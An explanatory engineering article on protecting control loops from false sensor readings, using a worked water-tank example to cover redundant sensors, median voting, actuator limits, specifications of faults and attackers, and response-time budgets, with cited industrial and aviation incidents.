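# Fixed hardware safeguards against corrupted sensor readings in automated control

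## The control loop, its false readings and its fixed safeguards

A control system keeps a physical quantity near a wanted value by measuring it and acting on the measurement. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, cruise control for the speed of a car, and an autopilot for the height of an aircraft. All of them depend on accurate measurements. When a sensor sticks, drifts or picks up interference, the control system keeps acting on the false reading, and it can do harm even though every other part works as designed. Engineers have long limited that harm with simple parts around the controller, such as spare sensors, filters, time delays, and stops that limit how far a valve can open. These are fixed safeguards, which do not learn or change their behaviour, so an engineer can calculate in advance how much damage a false reading could do. Whether this calculation still holds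 when the controller is a trained neural network is a newer question.

### The loop, and a tank to try it on

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the parts of a control loop. A sensor measures some property and sends the value to a controller. The controller works out a command from that value and a set point (the wanted value), and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command. The actuator changes the thing under control, which engineers call the plant. The sensor picks up the change, and the new reading alters the next command. This return path, called feedback, distinguishes a closed loop from an open one, which runs on established settings whatever the result.

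The University of Illinois course notes *ECE 486 Control Systems* use the flush toilet as an example, since its cistern refills to a set level and stops. The example from here on is a larger cistern, a tank 1.8 m high with a cross-section of 2 m², and the hazard is that it overflows. Water leaves at 5 L/s for every metre of level and enters through a valve that can pass 0 to 12 L/s. The controller moves the valve to hold the level at 1.0 m, where the inflow must match the outflow of 5 L/s.

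The stored water changes by inflow minus outflow. With the level h in metres, the inflow q in litres a second and time in seconds:

2000 dh/dt = q − 5h

The tank holds 2000 litres per metre of depth, and dividing 2000 by 5 gives the time constant, 400 s. Bazoune, in *Fluid Systems and Thermal Systems*, derives the same quantity by multiplying the outlet's resistance by the tank's area, here 200 × 2. After any change in inflow, the level moves about 63% of the way to its new resting point in 400 s.

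Suppose a false reading makes the controller open the valve fully and keep it open. The resting level would be 12/5 = 2.4 m, well above the rim. From 1.0 m the water follows

h(t) = 2.4 − 1.4 e^(−t/400)

and reaches 1.8 m after 339 s, a little under six minutes.

The straight-line outflow is a simplification that overstates how fast the tank drains at high levels, and so understates the risk of overflow. Kantor's *Step Response of a Gravity Drained Tank* states that water draining by gravity follows Torricelli's law, with an outflow proportional to the square root of the level. Under that law, an outlet passing 5 L/s at 1.0 m would pass only 6.7 L/s at the rim, where the straight line gives 9 L/s, and the tank would overflow after 264 s. The example uses the straight line to keep the arithmetic short, but calculations for a real tank should use the behavior of its actual outlet.

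### What false readings look like

A channel is one sensor with its own sensing line, wiring and electronics, and it gives one reading. An artefact is a reading that does not reflect the measured quantity, whether a fault, interference or an attacker caused it. Artefacts have no standard list of forms. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, found no consensus even on the names, and what one author calls a stuck sensor another calls a hard fault. Six forms cover most of the artefacts a designer meets. The table draws on the formulas and causes given by Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, on the fault list in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis* by Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), and, for spikes, on *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026). In the table, y is the reading and h is the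 true level.

| Form | Reading | Typical cause | Effect on the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | y = h except for a brief, large jump | Interference, static discharge, a momentary short in a cable | The valve jerks; one second fully open adds at most 3.5 mm |
| Frozen value | y = c | A jammed gauge | If c is below 1.0 m, the valve opens and stays open |
| Constant offset | y = h + b | Wrong calibration | A reading 0.3 m too low puts the water at 1.3 m |
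| Slow drift | y = h + b(t) | Ageing, long exposure to heat | The level creeps while the reading stays at 1.0 m |
| Noise | y = h + random error | Poor grounding, interference | The valve jitters; the tank averages most of it out |
| Lost signal | y = 0 | A lead losing contact | The controller treats the tank as empty and opens the valve |

Jombo and colleagues also list crosstalk between inputs and the hard-over, a jump past the top of the normal range. Readings can also arrive late, and a late reading does the same harm as a frozen one for as long as the delay lasts.

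*Tureis* (2026), a work on smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but producing wrong data. The second kind is harder to deal with, because a sensor with a steady offset gives readings that look normal, while electronics can flag a dead sensor line if the designer provides for it.

Feedback makes drift even harder to see. If the tank's reading falls behind the true level by 1 mm an hour, the controller raises the water to compensate, the display stays at 1.0 m, and after 33 days the water is at the rim. The only clue is the flow through the valve, which has risen from 5 to 9 L/s. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites earlier work by Chahine and Noura on heating and ventilation, in which the loop masked a faulty sensor or made the signs of the fault appear elsewhere.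 According to *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of fault tolerance, drift may go unnoticed until the controller saturates (drives its actuator against the stop) or starts to oscillate. Saturation would come too late for this tank, because it spills when the valve passes 9 L/s and the valve's stop is at 12 L/s.

### Written and learned controllers

The Illinois notes call the rule that maps sensor signals to actuator signals the control law. For the tank, an engineer could write it in one line:

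valve flow = 5 + K × (shortfall) + L × (shortfall added up over time)

The shortfall is 1.0 m minus the reading, and the engineer picks the constants K and L. The valve's range limits the result to between 0 and 12. Anyone with the constants and the past readings can work out what the valve will do next.

A learned controller does the same job with a mapping fitted to data by a training procedure. A neural network, for example, might use thousands or millions of fitted parameters to turn the last few minutes of readings into a valve command. Its designers chose the data and the training goal, but they did not specify how the controller should respond when the reading drops from 1.0 m to 0.2 m in a single step. If the training data contained no such drop, the command is whatever the fitted parameters happen to produce.

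Some evidence that this matters comes from forecasting. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting models with eight kinds of simulated sensor fault on four real datasets, including wind-turbine and air-quality records. Models with low error on clean data could degrade sharply under faults, and their ranking by clean error could differ from their ranking by error under the worst fault. The study deliberately left out closed-loop effects, so it does not measure what a learned controller would do to a tank. Its results are still a good reason not to treat accuracy on clean readings as a sign of safety on false ones.

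### Where the safeguards sit

A designer can put a fixed safeguard at nearly every step of the control loop. Redundant channels measure the same water level, and a voter combines them so that one bad channel cannot determine the result. A filter smooths the signal, making spikes much smaller before they reach the controller. Damping reduces rapid swings before they can drive the valve back and forth. A persistence delay postpones drastic action until the reading that calls for it has lasted a set time. After the controller, a safety filter uses an estimate of the plant's state, itself based on sensor readings, to identify and alter commands that would lead to harm. A rate limit caps how fast the command may change, and an authority limit caps how far the valve may open. Outside the loop, a high-level switch with its own sensor closes the inlet when the water passes a set height, whatever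 the controller's command.

Nuclear power offers the clearest case for keeping such layers simple and separate. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) describes American protection systems that generally share no hardware or software with the systems running the plant. The protection systems make no continuous adjustments, and once triggered, they complete their action. The regulator's safety analysis usually assumes no safety benefit from the ordinary control systems and treats their failures as events the protection systems must handle.

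That last rule makes the calculation possible. If the analysis assumes that the controller has failed, the controller's complexity doesn't affect the result, and only the protection layer needs checking. A level switch has one height to set and two states, and a technician can test both in an afternoon. The reasoning fails if whatever upset the controller can also upset the switch, which is why the two are kept separate. Separation is expensive. The National Research Council put the cost of safety-grade equipment at up to ten times that of commercial equivalents. It also noted an exception that allows protection and control to share some sensors of sufficient quality. Where false readings are a concern, that exception needs careful scrutiny, because a shared sensor sends the same artefact to both.

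The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England shows that safeguards can fail when they share a sensor with the control loop, and that a separate safeguard can fail too. This account follows *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority, the regulator for major industrial hazards. On 11 December 2005 petrol was flowing into a 6-million-litre tank when the level gauge froze at 03:05. Control-room staff closed the loop, filling tanks by watching for alarms. The tank's three alarms all used the frozen reading, so none could sound. A separate high-level switch should then have shut the pipeline valves, but it was inoperable. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was an anti-tamper device. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour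 exploded, injuring over 40 people.

### A limit in the valve, in firmware or in the controller

The same limit protects against different things depending on where it is placed. For example, the tank's inflow could be capped at 8 L/s. At that rate, the level settles at 1.6 m and the tank never overflows.

One way to set the cap is to install a smaller valve. *DARIA* (Giraldo, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues, 2020) introduces attack-resistant actuators with the example of an attacker who can overflow a tank through a valve that passes 470 L/s but may be unable to do so through one that passes 330 L/s. No reading, command or software update can get more water through a small valve, provided the supply pressure stays what the designer assumed. The drawback is that the cap also slows normal filling. Filling the example tank from empty to 1.0 m takes 216 s with the 12 L/s valve and 392 s with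 the smaller one.

The designer can also keep the large valve and put a small, separate circuit between it and the controller, with firmware that reduces any command above 8 L/s to 8 L/s. This limit applies to every command the controller sends, as long as the controller cannot rewrite the firmware. Unlike a small valve, the circuit can also allow a higher flow in a supervised filling mode. But the designer has to trust the firmware and control who may change the limit.

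The simplest version is a final line in the controller's own program that reduces any command above the limit to the limit. If the reading is false and everything else works, this line protects the tank as well as the small valve does. But a crash, a botched update or an intruder can disable the limit along with the controller. Giraldo and colleagues write that their limits can be physical or in software, and that the protection holds even when the attacker has the controller. For a software limit, that is true only if it runs somewhere the attacker has not reached. Training a learned controller to respect the limit is also not enough. A network penalised in training for opening the valve past 8 L/s will tend to stay below 8 L/s, but the penalty does not prevent it from going higher.

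### What a bound is, and what it rests on

A bound turns all this into a number. Fix a kind of artefact, K. For every artefact of that kind, compare the level the tank would follow with the level it would have followed on true readings, and note the widest gap. The bound is the largest of those gaps:

B(K) = the maximum, over all artefacts in K and all times t, of |h with the artefact − h without it|

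When the exact maximum cannot be computed, a larger number that is certain to cover it is enough. Giraldo and colleagues draw an ellipsoid around the states the plant could reach, because the exact set is too hard to compute. The ellipsoid is a bound rather than a test result because it contains all of those states. Their method also searches for attacks, and they note that finding one shows the system is unsafe, but finding none does not show that it is safe.

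The bound then depends on K. Suppose the tank has one channel, the water starts at 1.0 m, and K includes any false readings that last no more than 60 s. The worst response is to hold the valve fully open for the whole minute, which raises the water to 1.20 m, so the bound is 0.20 m. This also assumes that the controller stops adding water as soon as true readings return, which the law written above may not do, because its running total keeps the valve open for a while. The bound rises to 0.74 m if false readings can last 300 s, which would leave the water six centimetres below the rim. If they can last more than 339 s, the tank can overflow.

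A limit on the size of the error works the same way. If the offset never exceeds 0.3 m, any controller that holds its reading at 1.0 m will keep the settled water within 0.3 m of the target, however long the offset lasts. With an offset of 0.8 m, the water reaches the rim. This bound depends on the controller working correctly, whereas the 60-second bound allowed for the worst possible control until the readings were correct again.

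The number of corrupted channels matters as much. Mid-value selection passes on the middle of three readings, so one channel can be wrong by any amount for any length of time and the output still lies between the two true readings. If two channels go wrong together and agree on a false value, the controller receives that value, just as it would if it relied on a single faulty channel.

The 8 L/s valve doesn't depend on any of the three assumptions. Even if every channel is false, by any amount and forever, the water still stops at 1.6 m. But that figure depends on how outflow varies with water level. With the square-root outflow, the water would have to reach 2.56 m to settle at an inflow of 8 L/s, so the tank would spill. The cap would then have to be below 6.7 L/s. Giraldo and colleagues recall a 1999 speech in which Dorothy Denning, the computer-security researcher, said that people break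 systems proved secure by stepping outside the assumptions of the proof. In a tank, those assumptions can fail without an attacker. If debris blocks the outlet, even the normal 5 L/s fills the remaining 0.8 m in 320 s.

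## State which false readings must be survived and what harm they could do

A bound covers only the kinds of false reading that the designer has listed, so the designer makes this list before choosing a safeguard. For each kind, the designer records how many channels go wrong together, how large the error is, how long it lasts, how often it can recur, and whether its timing is random or chosen by a person. The designer also lists the plant states to avoid. This second list is easy to leave incomplete because a false reading can often do harm in two opposite directions. A tank can overflow or run dry, and an implanted heart device can withhold a needed pulse or give an unneeded shock.

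### Where artefacts come from

Some false readings have ordinary causes. A glucose sensor worn on the body measures sugar in the fluid under the skin. When the wearer sleeps on it, the pressure reduces local blood flow and the reading falls, as *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* explains. *Challenges of Wearable Biosensors and Ways to Overcome Them* describes a 2013 study in which individual sensors differed from the median by more than 25 mg/dL while people lay on them. This is a large error, since a normal fasting level is roughly 70 to 100 mg/dL.

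A falsely low glucose reading can lead an automatic insulin pump to harm the patient. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a report on a single case of childhood diabetes, describes false lows that made the pump reduce or stop insulin. High glucose often followed, possibly because the child had received too little insulin.

*Impact of micro‐mobility‐induced step reduction in healthy adults* treated three or more consecutive glucose readings below 50 mg/dL as suspect if readings above 80 mg/dL came within 30 minutes before or after them. The sensors took a reading every 15 minutes, so such a run spans at least half an hour. The rule suits healthy people, whose glucose seldom falls so low. In someone taking insulin, the same pattern could be a real and dangerous low, and a pump that ignored it might do more harm than a false reading would.

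Blockage can develop over years or within seconds. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) lists crystals, deposits and biological growth among the things that slow down industrial sensors and valves. Ice acts faster than these. In 2009 ice crystals probably blocked airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The measured speeds stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, the crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The ice affected at least two of the aircraft's three probes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it means a designer cannot simply assume that only one channel will be corrupted.

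Electromagnetic interference can corrupt a sensor's readings without touching it. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) aimed radio signals of under 10 W at implantable heart devices. In open air, the devices withheld pacing pulses or gave defibrillation shocks at distances of up to 1–2 m. In a salt-water bath, which imitates the body better, the range fell to under 5 cm. The team also tested a heart monitor on a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood. With the interference on, the monitor reported 66 beats a minute, a healthy pulse that would not have triggered an alarm for implausible values. The setup favoured the attack, because two of the monitor's leads hung loose within 5 cm of the antenna.

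Satellite-navigation spoofing sends a receiver false signals, causing it to calculate the wrong position. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARMOR*, a work on controlling drones, that small deviations can each look safe but together lead the drone onto a dangerous path. For example, if the false position drifts by 0.2 m/s, a check for sudden jumps would not detect it, and a drone that keeps correcting for the drift would be 60 m off course after five minutes.

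How much an error matters also depends on the plant. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") that most regular disturbances faster than about 5 Hz have little effect on flight-control loops. Errors in a rate sensor are worse because they accumulate. A gyroscope that reads one degree per second too high produces a heading error of 60 degrees in a minute. The designer therefore needs to know how long an artefact lasts, as well as its size, to judge the harm it could do.

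### How hard deliberate interference is

Xiao and colleagues graded published attacks on sensors by range, cost, equipment size and the knowledge required. Many of the radio-interference attacks reached no further than 10 cm, and several needed equipment costing more than $10,000. Sound has disturbed motion sensors from 7.7 m away. Lasers have injected false signals into microphones from 25 m away, though the laser needed a fixed mount. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack, which can make it look more practical than it is.

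The short ranges are not a safe limit either. *SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a second survey with the same short title, reviewed more than 80 works on deliberate electromagnetic interference. Most demonstrations took place close to the target or with direct access to it, mainly because they were proofs of concept. Researchers commonly assume that stronger amplifiers and better antennas would extend the range, but few have tested this.

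Interference that travels through the air weakens with distance. In *GhostTac* (2026), which tested touch sensors in a robot hand, the false force readings shrank steadily as the antenna moved away. At the highest power, though, the interference could still disable the sensor from 40 cm. Interference can also travel through cables, and *PowerRadio* (2024) reports an effect on sensors at 15 m through their power cables, even inside heavy metal enclosures. Jiang and colleagues class attacks through cables as requiring physical access. Both can be right, because an attacker who can reach the wiring doesn't need to be near the sensor. For the tank, the designer has to consider who can reach the power supply as well as who can get near the gauge.

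Jiang and colleagues also distinguish disrupting a system from controlling it. To force a chosen reading, an attacker needs detailed knowledge of the device's internal timing and usually practises on a similar device. Disruption takes far less knowledge and preparation, but it may be enough to cause harm at the tank. Any interference that pushes the reading well below 1.0 m opens the valve, even if the attacker didn't choose the exact value.

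Attacks are also limited in practice because the false reading usually ends when the interference does. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes existing attacks as hard to sustain after the signal stops and often specific to one type of sensor. It then investigates malicious circuits hidden inside the sensor, which would weaken both limits. Even without such circuits, the water that entered the tank during the attack remains there after the false reading ends.

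### Why failure rates do not describe an attacker

Engineers use probabilities to assess random faults. Suppose the level sensor fails once in ten years on average, and a failure can cause an overflow only if it begins during the one hour a week when a technician has the high-level switch out of service for testing. There are 168 hours in a week, so a failure would coincide with a test about once in 1,680 years. Many designers would accept that risk. But an attacker who knows the schedule can wait until the test to corrupt the reading, so the factor of 168 doesn't apply to attacks.

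Timing can matter just as much when the plant has several kinds of sensor. Xiao and colleagues describe work on self-driving cars in which satellite navigation dominated the combined position estimate whenever the other sensors were uncertain. An attacker who spoofed the satellite signal at those moments could take control of the estimate. The same false signal would look much less dangerous if its effect were averaged over a whole drive.

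An attacker can also respond to a failed attempt by trying again. Random faults can recur too, but not because an earlier one did no damage. If each attack has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

The false readings that are hardest to catch stay within the normal range. Jiang and colleagues describe this as typical of attacks that inject false signals into sensors. In the tank, an attacker could hold the reading at 0.95 m, which is an ordinary value. The controller would keep adding up the 5 cm shortfall and raise its command until the valve was fully open, and an alarm for readings below 0.5 m would not sound.

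The specification should describe an attacker by what they can reach and change, and assume they will use that access to do the most harm possible. A failure rate belongs in the entry for random faults, where it helps engineers decide how often to test and repair the equipment.

### How much time the tank allows

Process safety time is the time from the start of a failure to the resulting harm if nothing intervenes. *Process Safety Time*, published by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, takes this definition from the standard IEC 61508-2 and adds that the protection should be fast enough in the worst conditions. For the tank, the worst case is a false reading that opens the valve fully. The water then reaches the rim in 339 s, so that is the process safety time.

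The protection cannot use all of this time, because the high-level switch does nothing until the water reaches it. The water takes 177 s to reach a switch at 1.5 m, which leaves 162 s. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the oil refining trade magazine PTQ, also separates the time to trip from the time available for a response.

Dearden uses the term "process safety time" for the second part only, because nobody may know when the failure began. A common rule of thumb is that protection should respond within half of the process safety time, which here is half of 162 s, or 81 s. Applying the rule to the full 339 s would allow about 170 s, and a system that took that long after the switch tripped would let the tank overflow.

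The response has to cover detection, decision and actuation. Dearden calls the 50% rule somewhat arbitrary and prefers to estimate how much each part will slow down with age. A part that takes T seconds when new, and slows by G per cent a year, takes T × e^(GY/100) seconds after Y years. He suggests 7% a year as a starting figure where deposits may form, and 0.5% for electronics. If hard water leaves scale on the tank's float and valve, the sums are:

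| Stage | When new | Slowing per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: the float moves and the switch changes state | 5 s | 7% | 10.1 s |
| Decision: the logic waits and then sends the command | 20 s | 0.5% | 21.0 s |
| Actuation: the inlet valve closes | 35 s | 7% | 70.5 s |
| Total | 60 s | | 101.6 s |

The switch may also trip late. If it sits 2 cm too high, the water takes another 9 s to reach it. That leaves 153 s, which is still ample time for the old, slow protection to act.

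But that calculation uses the straight-line outflow. With the square-root outflow of a real gravity drain, the water rises from 1.5 m to the rim in only 108 s, and the misplaced switch reduces that to 101 s. The protection needs nearly 102 s, so after ten years the tank could overflow slightly. Lowering the switch to 1.4 m adds about 33 s. A faster valve would also help, as would cleaning the old one before it became so slow.

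### Two specifications that miss the danger

Suppose the specification names one false reading of up to 60 s. A single burst raises the water only from 1.0 m to 1.20 m, but false readings can recur, as they did in 2008 on Qantas flight 72, when a faulty unit sent out repeated spikes. If 60-second bursts, each within the specification, return after only 10 s of true readings, the level cannot recover in between. Even if the controller shuts the valve completely during every gap, the tank overflows in the eighth burst, just under nine minutes after the first one began.

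The gap between bursts needs its own entry. If 60 s of true readings follow each burst and the valve closes as promptly as before, the peak never exceeds 1.29 m. With the square-root outflow, the peak settles at about 1.5 m, which is below the rim but above the high-level switch, so the switch would shut the inlet.

A specification can also cover overflow thoroughly but omit the risk of the tank running dry. Suppose the tank contains an electric heater that burns out if the water falls below 0.2 m. A reading stuck at 1.3 m makes the controller close the valve, and the water drains away. The level drops to the heater after 644 s with the straight-line outflow, or 442 s with the square-root one. Capping the inflow at 8 L/s does not prevent this. The high-level switch can also cause it, because the switch closes the inlet if it trips falsely and stays tripped. The tank therefore needs a separate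 low-level switch that turns off the heater. If that switch opened the inlet instead, it would conflict with the high-level switch.

The completed specification below includes both harms. The 60-second figures for interference are assumptions that the designer would have to replace with site measurements. The attacker's entry has no time limit because someone who can sustain the interference has no reason to stop after a minute.

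| Entry | Specification for the tank |
|---|---|
| States to avoid | Water above 1.8 m; water below 0.2 m with the heater on |
| Random fault | One level channel, any value, from any moment until repair |
| Interference | All level channels together, any value, for up to 60 s at a time, any number of times, with at least 60 s of true readings in between |
| Attacker | All level channels together, any value including believable ones, at the worst moment, for any length of time |
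| Assumed to read true | The high-level and low-level switches, each with its own sensor, wiring and power supply |
| Time from failure to overflow | 339 s, or 264 s with square-root outflow |
| Time from failure to uncovered heater | 644 s, or 442 s with square-root outflow |
| Required response to high water | Switch at 1.4 m, no more than 2 cm too high; inlet shut within 134 s of the trip, even after ten years of slowing |
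| Required response to low water | Heater off before the level reaches 0.2 m |

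## Install redundant sensors and choose how they vote

The tank must stay safe even if one level channel starts showing a false value, whatever that value is, at any moment and continues until a technician repairs it. A controller with a single channel has no other reading to compare it with. A flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX had this weakness because it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the air meets the wing. A second channel reveals a disagreement but not which reading is wrong. With three channels, a simple fixed rule can pick a safe reading as long as no more than one is false.

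### The middle of three readings

The voting rule, mid-value selection, passes on the middle of the three readings. The two good readings are a and b, with a no higher than b, and the false one is x.

- If x is below a, the order is x, a, b, and the output is a.
- If x is above b, the order is a, b, x, and the output is b.
- If x is between a and b, the output is x itself.

The output always lies between the two good readings, however wrong the false channel is. If the good channels on the tank read within 2 cm of the true level, the controller's input is off by at most 2 cm.

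The mean of the three readings gives no such limit. Suppose the channels show 1.00, 1.02 and 0.00 m because the third has lost its signal. The middle value is 1.00 m, but the mean is 0.67 m. A controller that used the mean would add water until the mean reached 1.0 m, when the real level would be 1.49 m, above the high-level switch. If the failed channel could show −0.62 m, the controller would raise the water to the rim.

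Some systems use averages, with extra checks to catch a bad reading. When Airbus revised the A330's software after the upset on Qantas flight 72, it kept the average of two angle-of-attack sensors but added checks on the consistency of all three, according to *Angle or attack processing algorithm* from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. An average is protected from a bad reading only if the checks catch it, whereas the middle value tolerates one false channel without any checks.

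The proof extends to more channels. A system needs 2f + 1 channels to tolerate f false ones, and it uses the middle reading. Two false channels require five in total, and three require seven. At least f + 1 readings, including the middle one, are at or below the middle value. At most f of them are false, so at least one is good. The same holds for the readings at or above it, so the middle reading is either good itself or lies between two good readings. With only 2f channels, the f false ones could all agree on one value and the f good ones on another, and no rule could identify the good group from the readings alone.

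The selector is also easy to build. It takes the higher reading from each pair of sensors and outputs the lowest of the three results. For the tank's readings, those results are 1.02, 1.02 and 1.00, so the output is 1.00 m. A technician can check the whole rule with a few test inputs. The selector only works with readings that can be put in order, which rules out data such as camera images, where three images have no obvious middle one.

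### Voting on whether to act

A protection system such as the tank's high-level switch makes a yes-or-no decision, so its channels vote. The system can fail by missing a real danger or by acting when there is none, which engineers call a spurious trip. Choosing a voting rule means balancing the risk of one failure against the risk of the other.

In the table, each channel has a 1% chance of failing to signal when action is needed and a 1% chance of signaling when it isn't. The channels fail independently.

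| Rule for acting | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two out of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

One-out-of-two voting misses a danger only if both channels fail to detect it, but either channel can cause a spurious trip. It suits a plant that can stop at any time without harm. Two-out-of-two voting causes fewer spurious trips than a single channel but misses real dangers nearly twice as often. Two-out-of-three voting is common because it reduces both spurious trips and missed dangers compared with a single channel.

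A two-out-of-three vote gives the same result as mid-value selection followed by a comparison with the limit, because at least two of three readings are above 1.4 m exactly when the middle reading is. One false channel can therefore change the result of the vote only when the two good readings fall on opposite sides of 1.4 m, which means the water is within a couple of centimetres of the limit.

The best choice for the tank depends on what a spurious trip does. Closing the inlet by mistake lets the water level fall towards the heater, and then the low-level switch has to work. A designer who trusts that switch might choose one-out-of-two voting for high water and accept some lost production. Two-out-of-three voting relies less on the low-level switch but needs one more channel.

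Taking a channel out of service for maintenance changes how a two-out-of-three system votes. If the absent channel casts no vote, the remaining two must agree, so the system becomes two-out-of-two. If a technician instead sets the absent channel to "trip", either of the others can complete the vote, which amounts to one-out-of-two. The American nuclear standard IEEE-279 allows this second arrangement and also allows lowering the number of votes required. A fourth channel avoids the problem, because three still remain during a test. *Nuclear reactor power supply*, a patent by Cook held by Westinghouse, describes plants that typically measure each quantity with four sensors and act only when at least two show an abnormal condition. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025), on a new small reactor, lists two-out-of-four voting alongside two-out-of-two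 and two-out-of-three.

### Disagreement alarms and their thresholds

Three channels reliably protect against only one false channel. Suppose a channel on the tank sticks at zero and nobody notices. The middle value is then the lower of the other two, so the water stays close to 1.0 m. If another channel drops to 0.4 m, the readings are 0, 0.4 and 1.0, and the controller receives 0.4 m and opens the valve. Somebody has to find and repair the first fault before a second occurs.

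A discrepancy alarm sounds when two channels differ by more than a threshold. The threshold cannot be too small, because healthy channels never agree exactly. If each of the tank's channels can be 2 cm too high or too low, two healthy ones can differ by 4 cm, so a threshold below 4 cm would cause false alarms. For the same reason, Cook's signal selector discards a signal when it differs from the others by twice the allowable variation.

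Any error smaller than the threshold passes without an alarm. If a healthy channel on the tank reads 2 cm too high, a faulty one can read 6 cm too high and still differ from it by only 4 cm. With three channels this does little damage, since the middle value stays within the range of the healthy readings. With two channels, a controller that averages them would be 4 cm wrong, and one that used the faulty channel would be 6 cm wrong.

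Thresholds in service can be much wider than that. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, citing the French investigation, reports that the 737-800 displays a message when the left and right angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for at least ten seconds. For airspeed, the figures are 5 knots and five seconds. So one angle-of-attack sensor could be 9 degrees wrong for a whole flight, or 30 degrees wrong for nine seconds, without triggering the message. The margin is wide because air flows differently past the two sides of an aircraft in a turn or a sideslip, but a designer should not rely on such an alarm to catch smaller errors.

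Someone also has to work out what an alarm means. The ATSB investigated an Airbus A320 whose airspeed readings briefly disagreed. By the time the crew dealt with the alert, the readings matched again, and the crew concluded that the angle-of-attack sensors had disagreed. The procedure for that fault included a caution about false stall warnings, and the crew dismissed a real one on the approach.

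### One failed channel in a nuclear steam generator

The way sensors are wired in a nuclear plant can turn one fault into two problems. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot coolant from the reactor flows through tubes in a steam generator, a tall vessel of water, and boils the water to drive the turbine. The feedwater control system replaces the water that boils off. If the water falls too low, the reactor loses part of its cooling, so a separate protection system shuts the reactor down when at least two of three level sensors read low.

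In older designs, one of the three level channels also supplied the feedwater control, so a single fault could both create a danger and disable one of the channels meant to detect it. If the shared channel failed and showed too much water, the control system would cut the feedwater and the real level would fall. The failed channel would still show plenty of water and would not vote for the shutdown that was now needed, so both remaining channels would have to work to trigger it.

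IEEE-279 requires that if one random failure can both cause a dangerous control action and disable a protection channel, the remaining protection must still work after a second random failure. Two-out-of-three voting cannot meet this rule, because the second failure leaves only one working channel. Designers therefore added another way to shut down the reactor, which acted when the flow of water entering fell too far below the flow of steam leaving and either of the other two level channels showed low water. This addition required four more flow channels and existed only to satisfy the rule.

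A median signal selector allows three level channels to serve both feedwater control and protection. All three channels feed the selector through isolation devices, which stop an electrical fault in the control system from reaching the protection system. The selector passes the middle reading to the feedwater control. If one channel fails high, the control system still receives a good reading and keeps the water at the right level, so the protection system doesn't need to act. The rule that would require the design to withstand a second failure therefore no longer applies, and the two good channels are enough for a two-out-of-three vote. When two channels look faulty, the selector holds its last good output and transfers control to the operators, who need to take over promptly because the held value no longer follows the water level.

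It would be simpler to give the control system its own sensors. But Cook notes that sharing sensors reduces cost, maintenance and the number of cables through the wall of the containment building. Sharing also lets the control system act on the same measurements that could trip the plant, so it can steer away from a trip. The National Research Council's exception for shared sensors of sufficient quality covers this kind of design. The selector makes sharing much safer against a single fault, but two channels that fail together can still mislead both systems.

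The selector can also fail. *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control* (Thomas, Whaley and Federico, 2012) describes older analogue control systems as chains of parts in which any one failure could disturb the plant. If three good channels feed a single selector, its failure could do the same. Cook's design has two selectors, each feeding its own control channel, and test signals go into one while the other stays in use.

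It's harder to say how many shutdowns the selector has prevented. Thomas and colleagues report that nearly 40% of reactor trips in Westinghouse plants from 1979 to 1985 were connected in some way with feedwater control. Many happened while operators were controlling the feedwater by hand, often at low power, where the water level is hard to control because adding cold water first shrinks the boiling mixture, so the level drops before it rises. All three channels correctly measure this drop, so choosing among them would not help.

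### Separate sensing lines

Three sensors count as three separate channels only if they share no part that can fail. Many level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom of a vessel through a sensing line, a narrow tube that connects the sensor to the water. Suppose a designer saves money by fitting three pressure sensors to one tube. If scale blocks the tube, the sensors act as a single channel, because the scale traps the old pressure and all three keep showing the level at the moment of the blockage. Their readings agree, so the discrepancy alarm does not sound and the selector passes the frozen value to the controller.

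If each of the three sensors has its own tube and its own opening into the tank, a blockage affects only one sensor, and the other two outvote it. The tubes should also follow different routes, so that a dropped tool or cold draught cannot reach them all. Cables and power supplies should be separate too, because a shared one can carry interference to every sensor connected to it.

Separate lines do not help when the same cause affects all of them at once. Hard water runs through all three openings and may block them at about the same rate. Cleaning the lines one at a time, some months apart, at least keeps them from being equally dirty.

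### Sensors of different kinds

Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail in the same way. The tank could have a float, a pressure sensor at the bottom and an ultrasonic sensor pointing down from the lid. Scale can jam the float and foam can disrupt the ultrasonic sensor, but neither is likely to cause a matching error in the pressure sensor at the same time. The three readings will agree less closely, though. If readings from working sensors differ by 5 cm instead of 4, the alarm threshold has to rise and the middle value becomes a little less accurate.

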